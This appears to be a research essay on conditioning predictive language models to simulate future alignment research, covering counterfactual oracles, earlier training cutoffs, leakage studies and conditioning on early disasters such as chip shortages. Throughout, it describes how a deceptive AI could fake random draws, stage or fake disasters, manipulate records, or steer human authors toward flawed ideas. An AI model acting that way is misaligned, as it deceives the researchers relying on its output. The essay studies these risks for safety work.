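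Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, profits ranged from 0 to 25. If people saw it, a company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from forecasts that were erased before anyone saw them, and its error on those fell to zero, but its error on the forecasts people saw did not. For a company that would earn 6 if nobody saw the forecast, the trained network forecasts 6, and the company earns 7.8 once people see it. A forecast of 10.5 would have been exactly right once published, but the training did not steer the network toward it.

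The design also needs questions that an automated system can eventually check. An oracle can predict whether a medical treatment works only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. An oracle asked for a forum page from 2050 would not get its first reward until 2050. The operators also have to go without an erased answer. If they put the same question to a second oracle, the first may anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. Rubi and Johannes think in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that operators probably would ask again, perhaps in different words, because they would still want to know.

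A language model doesn't have to learn from rewards of this kind. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, showed that a system that only predicts the next observation in a series can serve the same purpose. The system receives a special message whenever an erasure occurs, and it makes every prediction as though it had just received that message. Comparing this prediction with the one it would make without the message also gives an estimate of how much its answer could influence events.

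### Letting a random number decide

Hubinger and colleagues propose something similar for conditioning a predictive model. People commit to consulting a true random number generator, such as one that measures a quantum process, and to ignoring the model's output if a certain number comes up. The user then conditions the model on people having made this commitment and that number having come up.

This avoids much of what made plain non-use suspicious. If the model's users have really made such a commitment, or are at least willing to, it is not strange for people in the simulated world to make it too. A deceptive AI can't make a truly random number come up more often, even if that number is very improbable. The number is therefore equally likely with and without such an AI, so observing it leaves the risk at q.

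But the model still gets only a record of the draw. In the simulated world, a deceptive AI might have hacked the generator or tricked people into trusting one that wasn't random. The table shows how much this matters when q is 0.001, depending on how likely a deceptive AI would be to fake the draw. It doesn't include any suspicion that the commitment itself might raise.

| Chance of the number coming up | Risk if the AI can't fake it | Risk if it fakes it 1 time in 1,000 | Risk if it fakes it 1 time in 10 |
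|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 9% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* leaves open whether people could rely less on improbable conditions by committing to give up the model and do something useful instead if they roll a 1 on a billion-sided die. The bottom row suggests that they could not, unless the model is almost certain that nobody could tamper with the die.

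A coin toss looks far safer, but few people would commit to obeying it. If one toss decided whether anybody could use the model before 2050, they would have an even chance of losing it altogether. A separate toss for each answer would be easier to accept, but ten answers would all go unread only once in 1,024 times, which brings back most of the improbability. People more readily make a commitment that will probably never require them to give anything up, but such a commitment has to depend on a number so rare that its appearance would be suspicious.

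Simulated people might also suspect that they are in a simulation. Seeing a rare number that stops them from using the model is very unlikely in reality but certain in a simulation conditioned on it. A researcher who initially puts the chance of living in such a simulation at 1 in 10,000 should raise it to about 9% after seeing a 1 in 1,000 number come up, and to near certainty after a 1 in a billion number.

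Simulated people who merely believe they live in a simulation do no harm, since some real people believe this too and a model can represent them accurately. Hubinger and colleagues worry about simulated people who get direct evidence of it and try to influence the world outside. They imagine a company that makes decisions by simulating an interview with Bill Gates, who might realize from the questions what his answers are for. A simulated alignment researcher who realized something similar might abandon the research, or write for the outside reader instead of for colleagues. The model could prevent this by never simulating people who notice anything odd, but then it might no longer predict them well. The model might also assign a higher probability to its own data being simulated, because a convenient random number is something one would expect in a simulation, and this would add to the risk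 of anthropic capture.

### Other models that anticipate the answer

Even a fair draw that made nobody suspicious would remove only one model's answer. Other companies' models would still exist in the simulated world, and people would read their predictions. If another model infers what the ignored model would have output and uses that in its own prediction, the ignored answer still influences events.

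Rubi and Johannes give the example of OpenAI and DeepMind each asking a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its own answer but people still read the other's, so each forecast depends on how the market would react to the other. In the earlier stock market example, two such oracles could settle on a 30% or a 95% chance of a crash, the same two fixed points as for a single ordinary oracle.

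They conclude that only fixed points are stable for such a pair, which is slightly too strong. In the traffic example, where a high forecast keeps drivers at home, one oracle could predict a 20% chance of a jam and the other 80%. Each would be right if people read only the other's forecast. The broader point still holds, because neither oracle is predicting a world without forecasts, and adding more oracles only lengthens the chain of forecasts.

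A single oracle can have the same problem. Suppose it predicts a world in which it doesn't exist, and somebody asks it an important question. The question is strong evidence that people want an oracle's opinion, so in that world they would most likely build another oracle and ask that one. If the replacement also predicts a world without itself, it predicts a further replacement, and the answer this chain produces may again be a fixed point.

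Developers could try to tie all their models to the same random number, so that everybody ignored every forecast at once. They would need the cooperation of every company that has a capable model or builds one during the simulated period. The user would then be asking for a world where all these companies make and keep an unprecedented agreement, which is again improbable enough to make a deceptive AI a serious alternative.

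### Why the simulated world must contain no powerful AI at all

Because of these indirect routes, Hubinger and colleagues are generally pessimistic about conditioning on people ignoring the model's output. They think the user probably has to ask for a world with no powerful AI systems. Another reason to ask for this is that correlated reasoning could lead the model to a self-fulfilling answer even when the simulated world contains similar models but not the model itself.

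This requirement is stricter than the one that came from the problem of deception, which was only that the world contain no hostile AI. In a future where every AI system is honest, a trusted public forecasting service might still publish its best estimate of which alignment methods will succeed. Researchers would choose their projects based on these estimates, so the present model would have to predict forecasts that partly make themselves true. The stricter requirement therefore excludes the service, even though it isn't hostile.

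Rubi and Johannes likewise conclude that oracles must be impossible in the simulated world, because people who merely lack one will build one. They do not know how to train a model to predict such a world, since developers have no world without oracles in which to check even some of its predictions. It is also unclear what counts as an oracle. Simple trading programs have contributed to sudden market crashes, and people can inflate an asset bubble without any machine. Any definition will probably rule out some harmless systems and allow some that the model's predictions could influence.

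A world without AI would also be less informative. People there might still do good alignment research, but, as Rubi and Johannes point out, they wouldn't develop good policies for delaying the deployment of AGI. They also couldn't do some alignment research, because much of today's alignment research consists of experiments on capable models that they wouldn't have.

Asking for a future without powerful AI is riskier than asking for one without hostile AI, because fewer natural futures qualify. Suppose that, without a deceptive AI at the start, 90% of five-year futures stay free of hostile AI, but only 1 in 1,000 is free of powerful AI altogether. If the probability q of a deceptive AI at the start is 0.001, and such an AI could fake either condition, the risk that the simulated future contains one is about 0.1% when the user asks for no hostile AI and 50% when the user asks for no powerful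 AI. To lower the second risk, the user needs to give a reason for the absence of AI that already has a fairly high probability under the model, such as an early disaster or a period before anyone had built powerful AI.

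## Moving the training cutoff back

Jermyn's first remedy is to train the model only on text from before some early date and ask it about the years just after. In 2015, for example, nobody consulted a strong predictive model because none existed, so a simulation of that year doesn't have to include a ban or disaster to explain their absence.

### Three dates

The remedy works only if the simulated period ends before anyone could plausibly have built a model like the one making the forecast. Suppose that a developer in 2026 arranges the dates like this:

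- The training cutoff is the end of 2014.
- The simulated period ends in 2019, so users ask only about the five years from 2015.
- The earliest date at which somebody could plausibly have built such a model is 2021.

The forecast depends on the model's own estimate of that last date, which it can base only on text from before 2015. If its estimate is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody builds a comparable model before 2020, then the natural probability that nobody uses one during the simulated period is 99.9%. In the earlier example of a model trained today, the probability of five years without such use was 1 in 100,000. However, some conditions a user might ask for, such as a huge increase in AI research from 2015 on, would bring the date forward.

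An early cutoff also lowers q and h. With the earlier illustrative figures (a q of 0.001 and an h of 2% a year), a five-year forecast from today carries a 91% risk of a deceptive AI if the condition has a natural probability of 1%. Text from before 2015 gives a model much less evidence for such an AI. If q falls to 1 in 1,000,000 and h to 1 in 100,000 a year, the risk for the same condition is about 0.5%. A condition with a natural probability of 1 in 1,000 would carry a risk of only 5%. Hubinger and colleagues describe this as shifting the baseline back in time, to the probability that the model would have given to a superintelligent AI existing then.

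Recent data can make forecasting a bad choice altogether, according to Lucassen's *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*. With n again as the prior probability that the simulated world is free of a manipulative AI, simulating a plan that has a chance c of success works better than carrying it out only if

n > 1 / (2 − c)

n has to be above about one half for a plan with little chance of success, and above two thirds for a plan with an even chance. Lucassen thinks n is probably high enough for now, unless developers have to include data so recent that n falls below one half.

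The early cutoff also removes the recursion. The answer reaches its readers in 2026, after the period it describes, so it can't change anything in that period. The simulated world also contains no other models that could predict the answer, or that are similar enough for their output to be correlated with it.

Jermyn thinks moving the training cutoff back seems like a robust solution. A model trained only on text from before 2015 already predicts a world without strong AI, so it doesn't need an improbable prompt, which would raise the probability it gives to strange explanations.

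### What the model loses

Training a strong model takes a huge amount of text, and Jermyn expected that a cutoff before the internet would leave too little. Several groups have since trained models on historical text, mostly to study the past or to see whether a model can anticipate later discoveries. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, which was the largest such model they knew of. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, trained on 54 billion tokens, nearly all from Harvard Library's books. For comparison, FineWeb, a public collection of English web text from 2013 onward, contains 15 trillion tokens.

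Luo and colleagues gave several historical models and two modern ones the same multiple-choice tests. ARC-Easy contains grade-school science questions, and HellaSwag requires choosing the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. Guessing would score about 25% on either.

| Model | Latest training text | Parameters | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 30% | 26% |
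| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 37% | 32% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43% | 36% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 56% | 50% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 51% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77% | 66% |

Talkie has eight times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, but does only about as well. Part of this shortfall comes from the tests, which use modern English. When Luo and colleagues rewrote suitable HellaSwag questions in the prose of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose to 40% and Qwen3-4B's fell to 54%. Levine and colleagues compared talkie with a model that had the same design and computing budget but was trained on web text. Removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the difference between their scores.

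Text quality is another problem, because somebody has to scan every page and convert it to text by machine. With conventional conversion software, a model learns only 30% as efficiently as it would from human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple automatic cleaning raises this to about 70%. Newer software built on language models makes fewer errors but sometimes inserts modern facts. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens of historical English, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Other languages may offer much less. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a project on pre-1918 Polish, has a corpus of 3.1 billion words.

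A cutoff in the 2010s weakens a model much less. The best model in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* averaged 58.1% on seven tests of reasoning and comprehension, compared with 69.2% for Google's Gemma-3-4B, which has a similar number of parameters. The version of the paper's model that scored 58.1% was trained on text up to the end of 2024, so most of the gap probably comes from a smaller training effort rather than missing years. A leading company could presumably do better, although a 2015 cutoff would leave it with less text than it uses now. Hubinger and colleagues suggest assembling large, rich datasets from the text available today, so that developers can still train good models on them much later.

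More computing power can't make up for the loss of recent knowledge. A model with a 2014 cutoff contains no information about the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, or about the Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018. Its simulated researchers could think about AI in general, but they would have no reason to study the systems that people now need to align. Users would have to work out whether the conclusions still applied.

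Users also can't ask about any year after the simulated period. An earlier cutoff would allow a longer period, since researchers who started in 1930 could work for decades before anyone built a strong AI. But the model would be weaker, and its researchers would have more left to discover. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie, when asked about 2026, described iron railroads across Europe and steamships that take ten days from London to New York. The fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five days, so talkie may have been repeating Victorian predictions instead of forecasting from 1930.

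### Using hindsight

A plain forecast of 2015 to 2019 would be little use, because anyone can read the actual research from those years. Users need a past that went differently and better, and hindsight can help them choose one. Lucassen imagines people in "20X5" who train a model on data up to "20X0". They then condition the model on their past selves carrying out a plan that nobody thought of at the time but now seems like it would obviously have worked.

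Moving the cutoff back works best when the better plan nearly happened. Suppose researchers in 2015 chose agenda A over agenda B for accidental reasons, A failed, and by 2026 it is clear that B would have succeeded. If the model assigns a 30% chance to the field choosing B, asking for a world that chose B carries a risk of only about 0.02%, using the figures for a 2014 cutoff. A user without hindsight might have to ask for success itself, and if the model assigned that a 1 in 1,000 chance, the risk would be 5%.

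The model's data stops in 2014, so nothing in it contradicts the news that the field chose B. Lucassen warns that some risk remains, because the plan may depend on an insight that was unlikely at the time. The model also has to be able to work out what five years of research on B would have found. Users who can already tell that B would have worked must know a good deal about it, which limits how much they can learn from the forecast.

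### A model that knows it exists

Hubinger and colleagues point out that the early cutoff removes the recursion only if the model doesn't treat its own answer as written in the past. A model with a 2014 cutoff might treat the present as January 2015. It would then predict that people in 2015 will read its answer, and might search for a self-fulfilling forecast.

*LLMLagBench* found that models often misjudge where their training data ends. The developer could tell the model that the year is 2026, but the experiments on verb tense suggest that a model can repeat a stated year without treating it as the present. If the model did treat 2026 as the present, its predictions would also reflect the fact that somebody had built a strong predictive model by then.

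However early the cutoff, the model's own existence is evidence about what happened afterward. Hubinger and colleagues consider this the main gap in the remedy. The model might also infer its size, its design and how much text it learned from. It could then treat its existence as a fixed fact and make every simulated history lead to its creation. If the user asked for a world that bans advanced chips in 2015 and keeps the ban for a century, such a model would conclude that the ban failed.

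The effect can be large even for a short period and a mild condition. Suppose that, based only on text up to 2014, the model assigns a 2% probability to anyone building an AI as capable as itself by 2026. A deceptive AI that arose by 2019 would presumably be that capable. Learning that such a capable AI exists in 2026 therefore makes a deceptive AI by 2019 fifty times as likely, raising its probability from about 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 400. For a condition with a natural probability of 1%, the risk rises from 0.5% to 20%.

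The model could also use other evidence about itself to rule out having existed at earlier dates. If it could detect that it had hundreds of billions of parameters, it might infer that nobody had enough computing power to train it before 2020. But its estimate of when people could build it is uncertain, and different conditions lead to different dates. Hubinger and colleagues note that it could therefore predict its own existence before it actually existed.

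They think the resulting forecasts might be acceptable if the forecasts would be self-fulfilling only in other worlds. An answer designed to influence readers in 2018 might have no particular effect on readers in 2026. But a forecast that is self-fulfilling in many different worlds could still be dangerous in ours.

Developers would find it hard to hide all signs of a model's origin from it. Luo and colleagues report that a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". A capable model could infer a lot from that phrase about when its data was collected. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues removed web addresses, library stamps and catalog numbers.

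Teaching a historical model to answer questions gives it more clues. Levine and colleagues used etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias from the period for the first stage of talkie's conversational training. But they then had Anthropic's Claude grade its answers, and after this stage an earlier version of talkie wrote in listicles. Luo and colleagues used stricter training examples, in which every word of an answer had to come from a single historical passage, apart from a short list of common function words. A user could avoid this training by giving the pretrained model the beginning of a document, as in the original proposal, but the prompt would have to look like something from the period.

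### Text from after the cutoff

Some later text gets into nearly every collection of old documents. The Decoder gives the example of a 1925 book with a preface from a 1960 edition. TypewriterLM had learned about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, and Luo and colleagues traced this to the way the library dates journals. Its catalog can list a journal under the year of its first issue, so later volumes of any journal founded before 1913 could pass the filter.

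To measure such leaks, Luo and colleagues asked historical models about 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. Under the strict standard, a correct answer had to give the right year and add accurate information. The relaxed standard did not require the right year. No model scored above 0.1% on the strict standard or 0.9% on the relaxed one for events after its cutoff.

These figures are low partly because the models have poor general knowledge. The version of TypewriterLM with the highest strict leakage, 0.1%, correctly described only 6.2% of events from before its cutoff. The conversational version of talkie correctly described 34.5%. The ChronoGPT-Instruct models from He and colleagues, which have yearly cutoffs from 1999, gave a clearer result. For cases from before their cutoffs, they were right in 67 of 83 about US presidents and 76 of 80 about major events. They were right in none from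 afterward. The test covered only well-known facts, though.

A model can have leaked knowledge without using it in a given answer. Levine and colleagues found that talkie had learned some details of the Second World War, the founding of the United Nations and the division of Germany. Yet The Decoder reports that when asked whether a second world war was coming, talkie answered that "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". Asking a model directly about later events may therefore fail to reveal knowledge that would affect its other answers.

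Other tests can find leaks where there are none. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) gave models only a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter was above 2%. It measured how often a model rated a strong-growth quarter above a weak-growth one, which a random guesser would do half the time. A model with a 2011 cutoff did so 60% of the time for quarters from 2012 to 2024, which it could not have known about, because its general assumptions about dates happened to fit the period. Six of seven modern models did clearly better than a set of models that never saw text from after the events, so they probably did remember something. A fair test for leaks has to include a comparison with models that could not have known the answers.

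None of these studies measured how much knowledge that strong AI was coming leaked through, though that leak matters most here. A few misdated pages about ChatGPT could undo much of the benefit of a 2014 cutoff, even if the model still couldn't identify the winner of the 2016 presidential election. Developers could search for pages that mention ChatGPT by name, but finding every text that only hints at it would be harder.

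### Asking a modern model about a different past

Keeping all the recent data and asking the model about a past that differs from the one it has read about would take far fewer resources. Hubinger and colleagues call this very promising if the model generalizes well. A user could choose a starting point long before AI, add observations that rule out anyone building it, and let the simulated researchers work for centuries.

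But the model's training data contradicts those observations. If the data extends to 2022 and the user describes a nuclear war in 2020, the model might treat the description as a request for an imaginary past, as fiction, or as evidence that a deceptive superintelligence has manipulated the records. Jermyn describes a less dramatic failure, in which a user conditions on events that should have prevented the Industrial Revolution, but airplanes still appear in the simulation because the training data is full of them. Jermyn therefore assumed that a model could handle only conditions on events after its cutoff.

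Researchers have tested a simple version of this request by telling models to ignore everything after a given date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models from 2024 and 2025 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only what people knew before 2023. The answers to 201 of the questions became known before every model's training cutoff, and the answers to the other 276 became known after every cutoff. A model that ignored later events should do equally well on both sets. Without the instruction, the models did much better on the questions whose answers they could have read. The instruction removed only 48% of that advantage. It removed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because people write much more about elections and wars.

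The later questions could have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions from the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered those months, had a quadratic loss of 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose training data ended earlier, had a loss of 0.204. DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 on questions whose answers could not have been in either model's training data, which is good evidence that its advantage on the late-2024 questions comes from memory.

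Models trained to reason at length made good forecasts but were worse at ignoring information from after 2022. The remaining gap between the two sets of questions was 0.086 for them and 0.064 for the others. 98.8% of their written reasoning referred to nothing after 2022, so a reader would usually have found no sign that later information had affected the forecast.

Better instructions help somewhat. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested three models on questions whose answers depend indirectly on events after a stated cutoff. With a basic instruction to forget later events, the models answered correctly 39% to 62% of the time, depending on the model. When they restated the cutoff and then recalled relevant facts with their dates, this rose to 59% to 70%. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step cut its success rate from about 50% to 25%, possibly because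 longer reasoning brought up more of what it was supposed to ignore.

The prompt's wording also matters. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) found fewer leaks when the prompt said to use only information from before May 2009 than when it said to assume today is in May 2009. Stating the cutoff before the question worked better than stating it afterward. The paper also describes training models to check a draft answer for facts from after the cutoff. This check should catch explicit mentions of such facts, but Li and colleagues' results suggest that later knowledge can shape a forecast without appearing in the text.

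Indirect influence is a serious problem for a request about alignment research. Almost everything about a simulated 2018 depends on what people expected from AI, and a model trained on later data can easily make the simulated researchers too farsighted. That data also contains evidence that predictive models exist and that many people consult them. If an instruction to ignore this information only partly works, the model may add strong AI to the simulated period without the user asking for it.

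Developers could go further and filter out training data that contradicts the user's condition. Hubinger and colleagues suggest this, so that the remaining data describes the desired world. The model might then learn to predict the filter, and developers would have to train a different model for every condition. Lucassen considers removing data that makes a manipulative AI seem likely. This would lower the model's prior for such an AI but also make the model less capable, and the research it produces might be too poor to use.

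### Removing AI-written text

Another way to discard less data is to keep recent data but remove everything that an AI wrote. Hubinger and colleagues hope that the model would then learn a "camera" that records only human writing. The training data could still include a great deal about AI systems, but the model would never have to predict their output. If it applied the same camera to the future, it would produce only what humans would write, even when simulating a world full of AI.

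The model can learn this rule only if the rule fits the training data, and a small amount of AI text is enough to contradict it. Suppose AI wrote 24% of a collection of 15 trillion tokens, which is about the share of web pages that now contain AI text. A filter that caught 99% of it would leave 36 billion tokens, two thirds as much text as TypewriterLM was trained on. That would give the model plenty of evidence that AI text sometimes gets through. It might even learn to predict the AI text that the filter misses, which would be the text that looks most human.

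Even with a perfect filter, it would be unclear what the model had learned. The training data would fit both a camera that never records AI text and one that leaves it out only before 2026. Hubinger and colleagues say nobody yet understands how to control which of these a model learns.

Their most serious objection is that a deceptive AI could work through human authors. It could persuade human researchers of a subtly flawed idea, fund those who already believe it, or pay people to publish its arguments under their own names. An accurate model of human writing would then reproduce the flaw. The filter also doesn't lower q or h, because the recent data still describes advanced AI. At most, it lowers the probability that a deceptive AI controls the page's content, and only if the AI would have trouble finding human authors.

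The recursion also persists even if every AI in the simulated world is honest, because a post that passes the filter can still depend on a forecast its human author read.

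## Conditioning on an early disaster

Jermyn's second remedy keeps the recent training data and changes the simulated future. The user asks for a world where, soon after the data ends, an event stops people from using the model and hinders every other advanced AI. If the supply of AI chips collapsed in January, for example, the researchers writing for the forum over the next ten years might have no strong models to consult. A deceptive AI would also be less likely to arise during those years.

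### Candidate events

Jermyn's first examples were a worldwide shortage of GPUs, the chips that run most AI, and a policy change banning generative models. He also suggested a US ban on exporting AI chip designs. American companies design most of these chips, but factories abroad make them, so a ban would delay production a few years while companies built new factories in the United States. Jermyn considered this a mild condition, because the US has often adopted protectionist policies and could call the chips a matter of national security.

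Hubinger and colleagues also list a natural disaster that destroys chip factories, a breakdown in international relations that damages supply chains, a large rise in the price of computing power, an "AI winter" in which interest and funding collapse, and a catastrophic solar flare. Their most extreme example is an all-out nuclear war that sets civilization back but leaves enough AI safety researchers alive to keep working for a long time. Users can condition on any of these events without wanting it to happen, as long as the model gives it a reasonable probability and predicts that it would slow AI substantially.

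These events would hinder AI in different ways. A ban on generative models might leave companies free to build other kinds of AI, or to keep building generative models in secret. An AI winter would take away investment but leave existing data centers running. Losing the chip factories would stop the supply of new chips without affecting the old ones. Of these events, only a nuclear war or a very severe solar flare would be likely to shut down many existing machines.

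### Why a disaster is better than plain non-use

If the user asks only for a world where nobody consults the model, a deceptive AI becomes one of the likelier explanations for why nobody does. Specifying a disaster provides another explanation, but it doesn't make the condition more probable. A disaster that reliably ended all use is only one way that people could stop consulting the model, so it can't be more probable than their stopping for any reason.

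Conditioning on a lack of chips gives the user a better kind of world than conditioning on non-use alone. Non-use alone also covers worlds where the public has turned against these models while companies keep building powerful AI in private, and the yearly risk h stays as high as before in those worlds. A lack of chips would reduce both the use of the model and the chance of other advanced AI, which is why Jermyn preferred it.

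A deceptive AI might also be less likely to stage a chip disaster, since it needs chips too. That would lower p, the probability that the AI produces what the user asks to see. But the model receives only reports of the disaster, and an AI that controlled the internet could fake those without damaging a factory. It might also want a real shortage if it already had enough chips and hoped to hold back its rivals. The calculations here therefore assume the worst case, p = 1.

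### A ten-year comparison

Suppose h is 3% and q, the probability that a deceptive AI already exists, is 0.001. An unconditional ten-year forecast then carries a risk of about 26%, nearly all of it from AIs that arise during that period.

Suppose the user adds an immediate disaster that has a natural probability c of 1% and cuts h to 0.2%. The probability that a deceptive AI existed from the start rises from 0.1% to 9%, because such an AI could have staged the disaster. But if none existed, the chance that one arises within ten years is only 2%. The total risk falls to about 11%.

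If q is 0.01 instead, the risk is 27% in the forecast without a condition and 51% in the forecast conditioned on the disaster. Jermyn had warned that this remedy might, on balance, make a deceptive AI more likely. The table adds a milder and a more severe event, again with made-up probabilities.

| Event | Natural probability c | Yearly risk h afterward | Ten-year risk if q is 0.001 | Ten-year risk if q is 0.01 |
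|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3% | 26% | 27% |
| Mild setback | 20% | 2% | 19% | 22% |
| Serious disaster | 1% | 0.2% | 11% | 51% |
| Collapse of industry | 0.05% | 0.01% | 67% | 95% |

For a disaster that cuts h from 3% to 0.2%, the remedy lowers the ten-year risk only if c is at least about three times q. When q is 0.01, the mild setback is the only event in the table that lowers the risk, and it does so only slightly.

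Conditioning on a disaster helps more over long periods. When q is 0.001, the fifty-year risk is 78% without a condition and 18% with the serious disaster. But that assumes h stays low for all fifty years, and people would presumably start rebuilding. If h returned to 3% after five years, even the ten-year risk would be 23%, hardly lower than with no disaster.

### Why it has to be early

These figures assume that the disaster strikes at the start of the simulated period. If it strikes a year later, a deceptive AI has a year to arise and stage it. With q at 0.001, the ten-year risk is then 77% instead of 11%. Even a one-month delay raises the risk to 28%, slightly worse than asking for no disaster.

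But the earlier the event has to happen, the less probable it is. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, gave a 12% chance that a third world war would kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years. Spread evenly, that is about 1.3% for the first year and 0.1% for the first month. Even if such a war cut h to 0.2%, asking for it within the first year would carry a risk of 72%, and within the first month, 77%.

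Those last figures depend heavily on the assumption that every deceptive AI that arose meanwhile would fake a world war, which seems far too pessimistic. If only one in a hundred of the AIs that arose during the first year would fake one, the 72% falls to about 14%. The case for this remedy may therefore depend less on how likely disasters are than on how willing and able a new AI would be to fake one. Nobody has a good estimate of that.

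The remedy might work better with government decisions than with natural disasters. When a legislature is about to vote on a ban, much of the ban's probability falls within a few weeks, whereas an earthquake could come in any month. A user could look for a decision that was still pending when the training data ended.

A very early date also conflicts with the fact that the model exists, because developers need months to finish a model after they stop collecting data. If the condition describes a total loss of AI chips on the day after the cutoff, a model that also conditions on its own existence has to infer that somebody still had enough chips to train it.

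### How severe it should be

More severe events are usually more likely to stop AI development, but they are less probable. For the same ten years and the same death toll, Samotsvety put the chance of a volcanic disaster at 1% and a solar storm at 0.2%. A world war is much more likely than either, but the chip industry would survive many such wars, and governments at war might spend heavily on military AI.

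The probability of a war also includes wars that an AI helped to cause. Samotsvety's categories overlap, so a biological weapon invented by an AI and used in a world war would count under AI, biological weapons and war. The value of c should include only what would happen without a deceptive AI, so a user who took 12% as the value of c would be somewhat too optimistic.

A severe disaster also leaves fewer people to do the research. If a nuclear war reduced the field to a tenth of its size, ten years of simulated work might amount to one ordinary year, and probably less if the survivors had to spend their time finding food. They also couldn't run experiments on capable models, while a milder event might still allow small ones. A user who wants research has reason to choose the mildest event that keeps h low enough.

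The model's estimates of how likely a disaster is, and how much it would slow AI, may differ from its users' estimates. Hubinger and colleagues point out, for example, that the model might give a major nuclear war a far lower probability than users do. Human forecasters are unsure too. Samotsvety's range for a third world war runs from 5% to 40%, and the low end of its range for a solar storm is about 300 times smaller than its main estimate. Users who ask the model beforehand how likely a disaster is should also ask how much it would slow AI, because a model that predicts developers would recover within a year would simulate that recovery.

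In *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, Lucassen advises choosing the broadest condition that is sufficient for the desired outcome. Suppose an earthquake, a war and an embargo could each halt chip production, with probabilities of 0.3%, 0.5% and 0.2%. If q is 0.001, asking for the earthquake gives a 25% chance that a deceptive AI was already at work. Asking for a halt from any of the three causes lowers that chance to 9%. A broad condition is harder to express in a prompt made of news articles, since a reporter covering the end of chip production would surely mention the cause.

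### Delaying AI before changing society

A disaster delays advanced AI only for as long as society takes to recover. To get thousands of years of research, Jermyn proposed first using an event such as the export ban to delay advanced AI. The user would then add conditions that lead society away from wanting AI before asking for the long research program. His example of such a condition was a religion whose followers see dignity only in the products of human work and might put their efforts into exploring space in person.

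Jermyn insists on this order. If a request starts with several unlikely, related changes in people's values, a plausible explanation is that an AI is steering them. That explanation is much less plausible if something has already made AI very unlikely during the years when those changes take place.

Suppose the religion takes thirty years to spread and has a natural probability of 30%. Let q be 0.001 and h be 3%, and assume again that any deceptive AI would stage whatever the user wants to see. Without a disaster, the risk after thirty years is 83%. If the serious disaster from the table comes first and keeps h at 0.2%, the risk is 36%. If the religion spreads first and the disaster follows, the risk is over 99%, because an AI has had thirty years to arise and stage both.

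Putting the disaster first doesn't make it safe to condition on an improbable religion. If the religion's natural probability is 1% instead of 30%, the risk is 94%, because the disaster has no effect on an AI that existed from the start, and the natural probabilities of the disaster and the religion multiply.

Jermyn therefore suggested starting with very mild conditions and exploring gradually, perhaps a month at a time, in search of a likely and entirely human path away from AI. That would show users which changes are plausible under the model. But many mild conditions can be very unlikely to hold together. Fifty of them, each with a 90% chance of holding given the ones before, have a joint probability of about 0.5%. Users who kept choosing the most promising of several simulated months would also end up with an improbable history, even if no single choice looked strange.

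In a comment on the proposal, one reader expected people to build dangerous AI before they had a model good enough to simulate a thousand years. Jermyn wasn't sure. He thought that simulating twice as long should take at most twice as much computing power, so good results from short simulations might persuade somebody to pay for longer ones.

### Chip controls since 2022

A policy close to Jermyn's export ban followed within three months of his post. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) announced limits on China's ability to buy advanced chips, build supercomputers and manufacture advanced semiconductors. The controls applied to one country, while Jermyn's ban would have disrupted production for everyone. Still, they support his view that such a policy was plausible,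 which suggests c is fairly high for this kind of event.

They are less encouraging about h. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports that the US tightened the rules in 2023 to stop Chinese companies from ordering chips through overseas affiliates. Many of them then rented computing power from data centers abroad, especially in Southeast Asia. Others used smuggled chips, and some large computing clusters in China contain them, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. Chinese developers kept releasing strong models throughout.

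Policies can also change direction. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of Nvidia's H200 chip and less advanced ones. In November the US tightened its rules again by requiring licenses for overseas data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. A model trained on this history would have little basis for predicting that a ban will last ten years.

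The November rule may slow Chinese developers more than the earlier ones did. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, has released a major model about every six months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that the company expects this interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. But the pressure encourages Chinese companies to switch to domestic chips. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the analyst Kyle Chan expects the gap with leading US models to widen in the near term, but the switch could make Chinese AI less vulnerable to outside restrictions over time.

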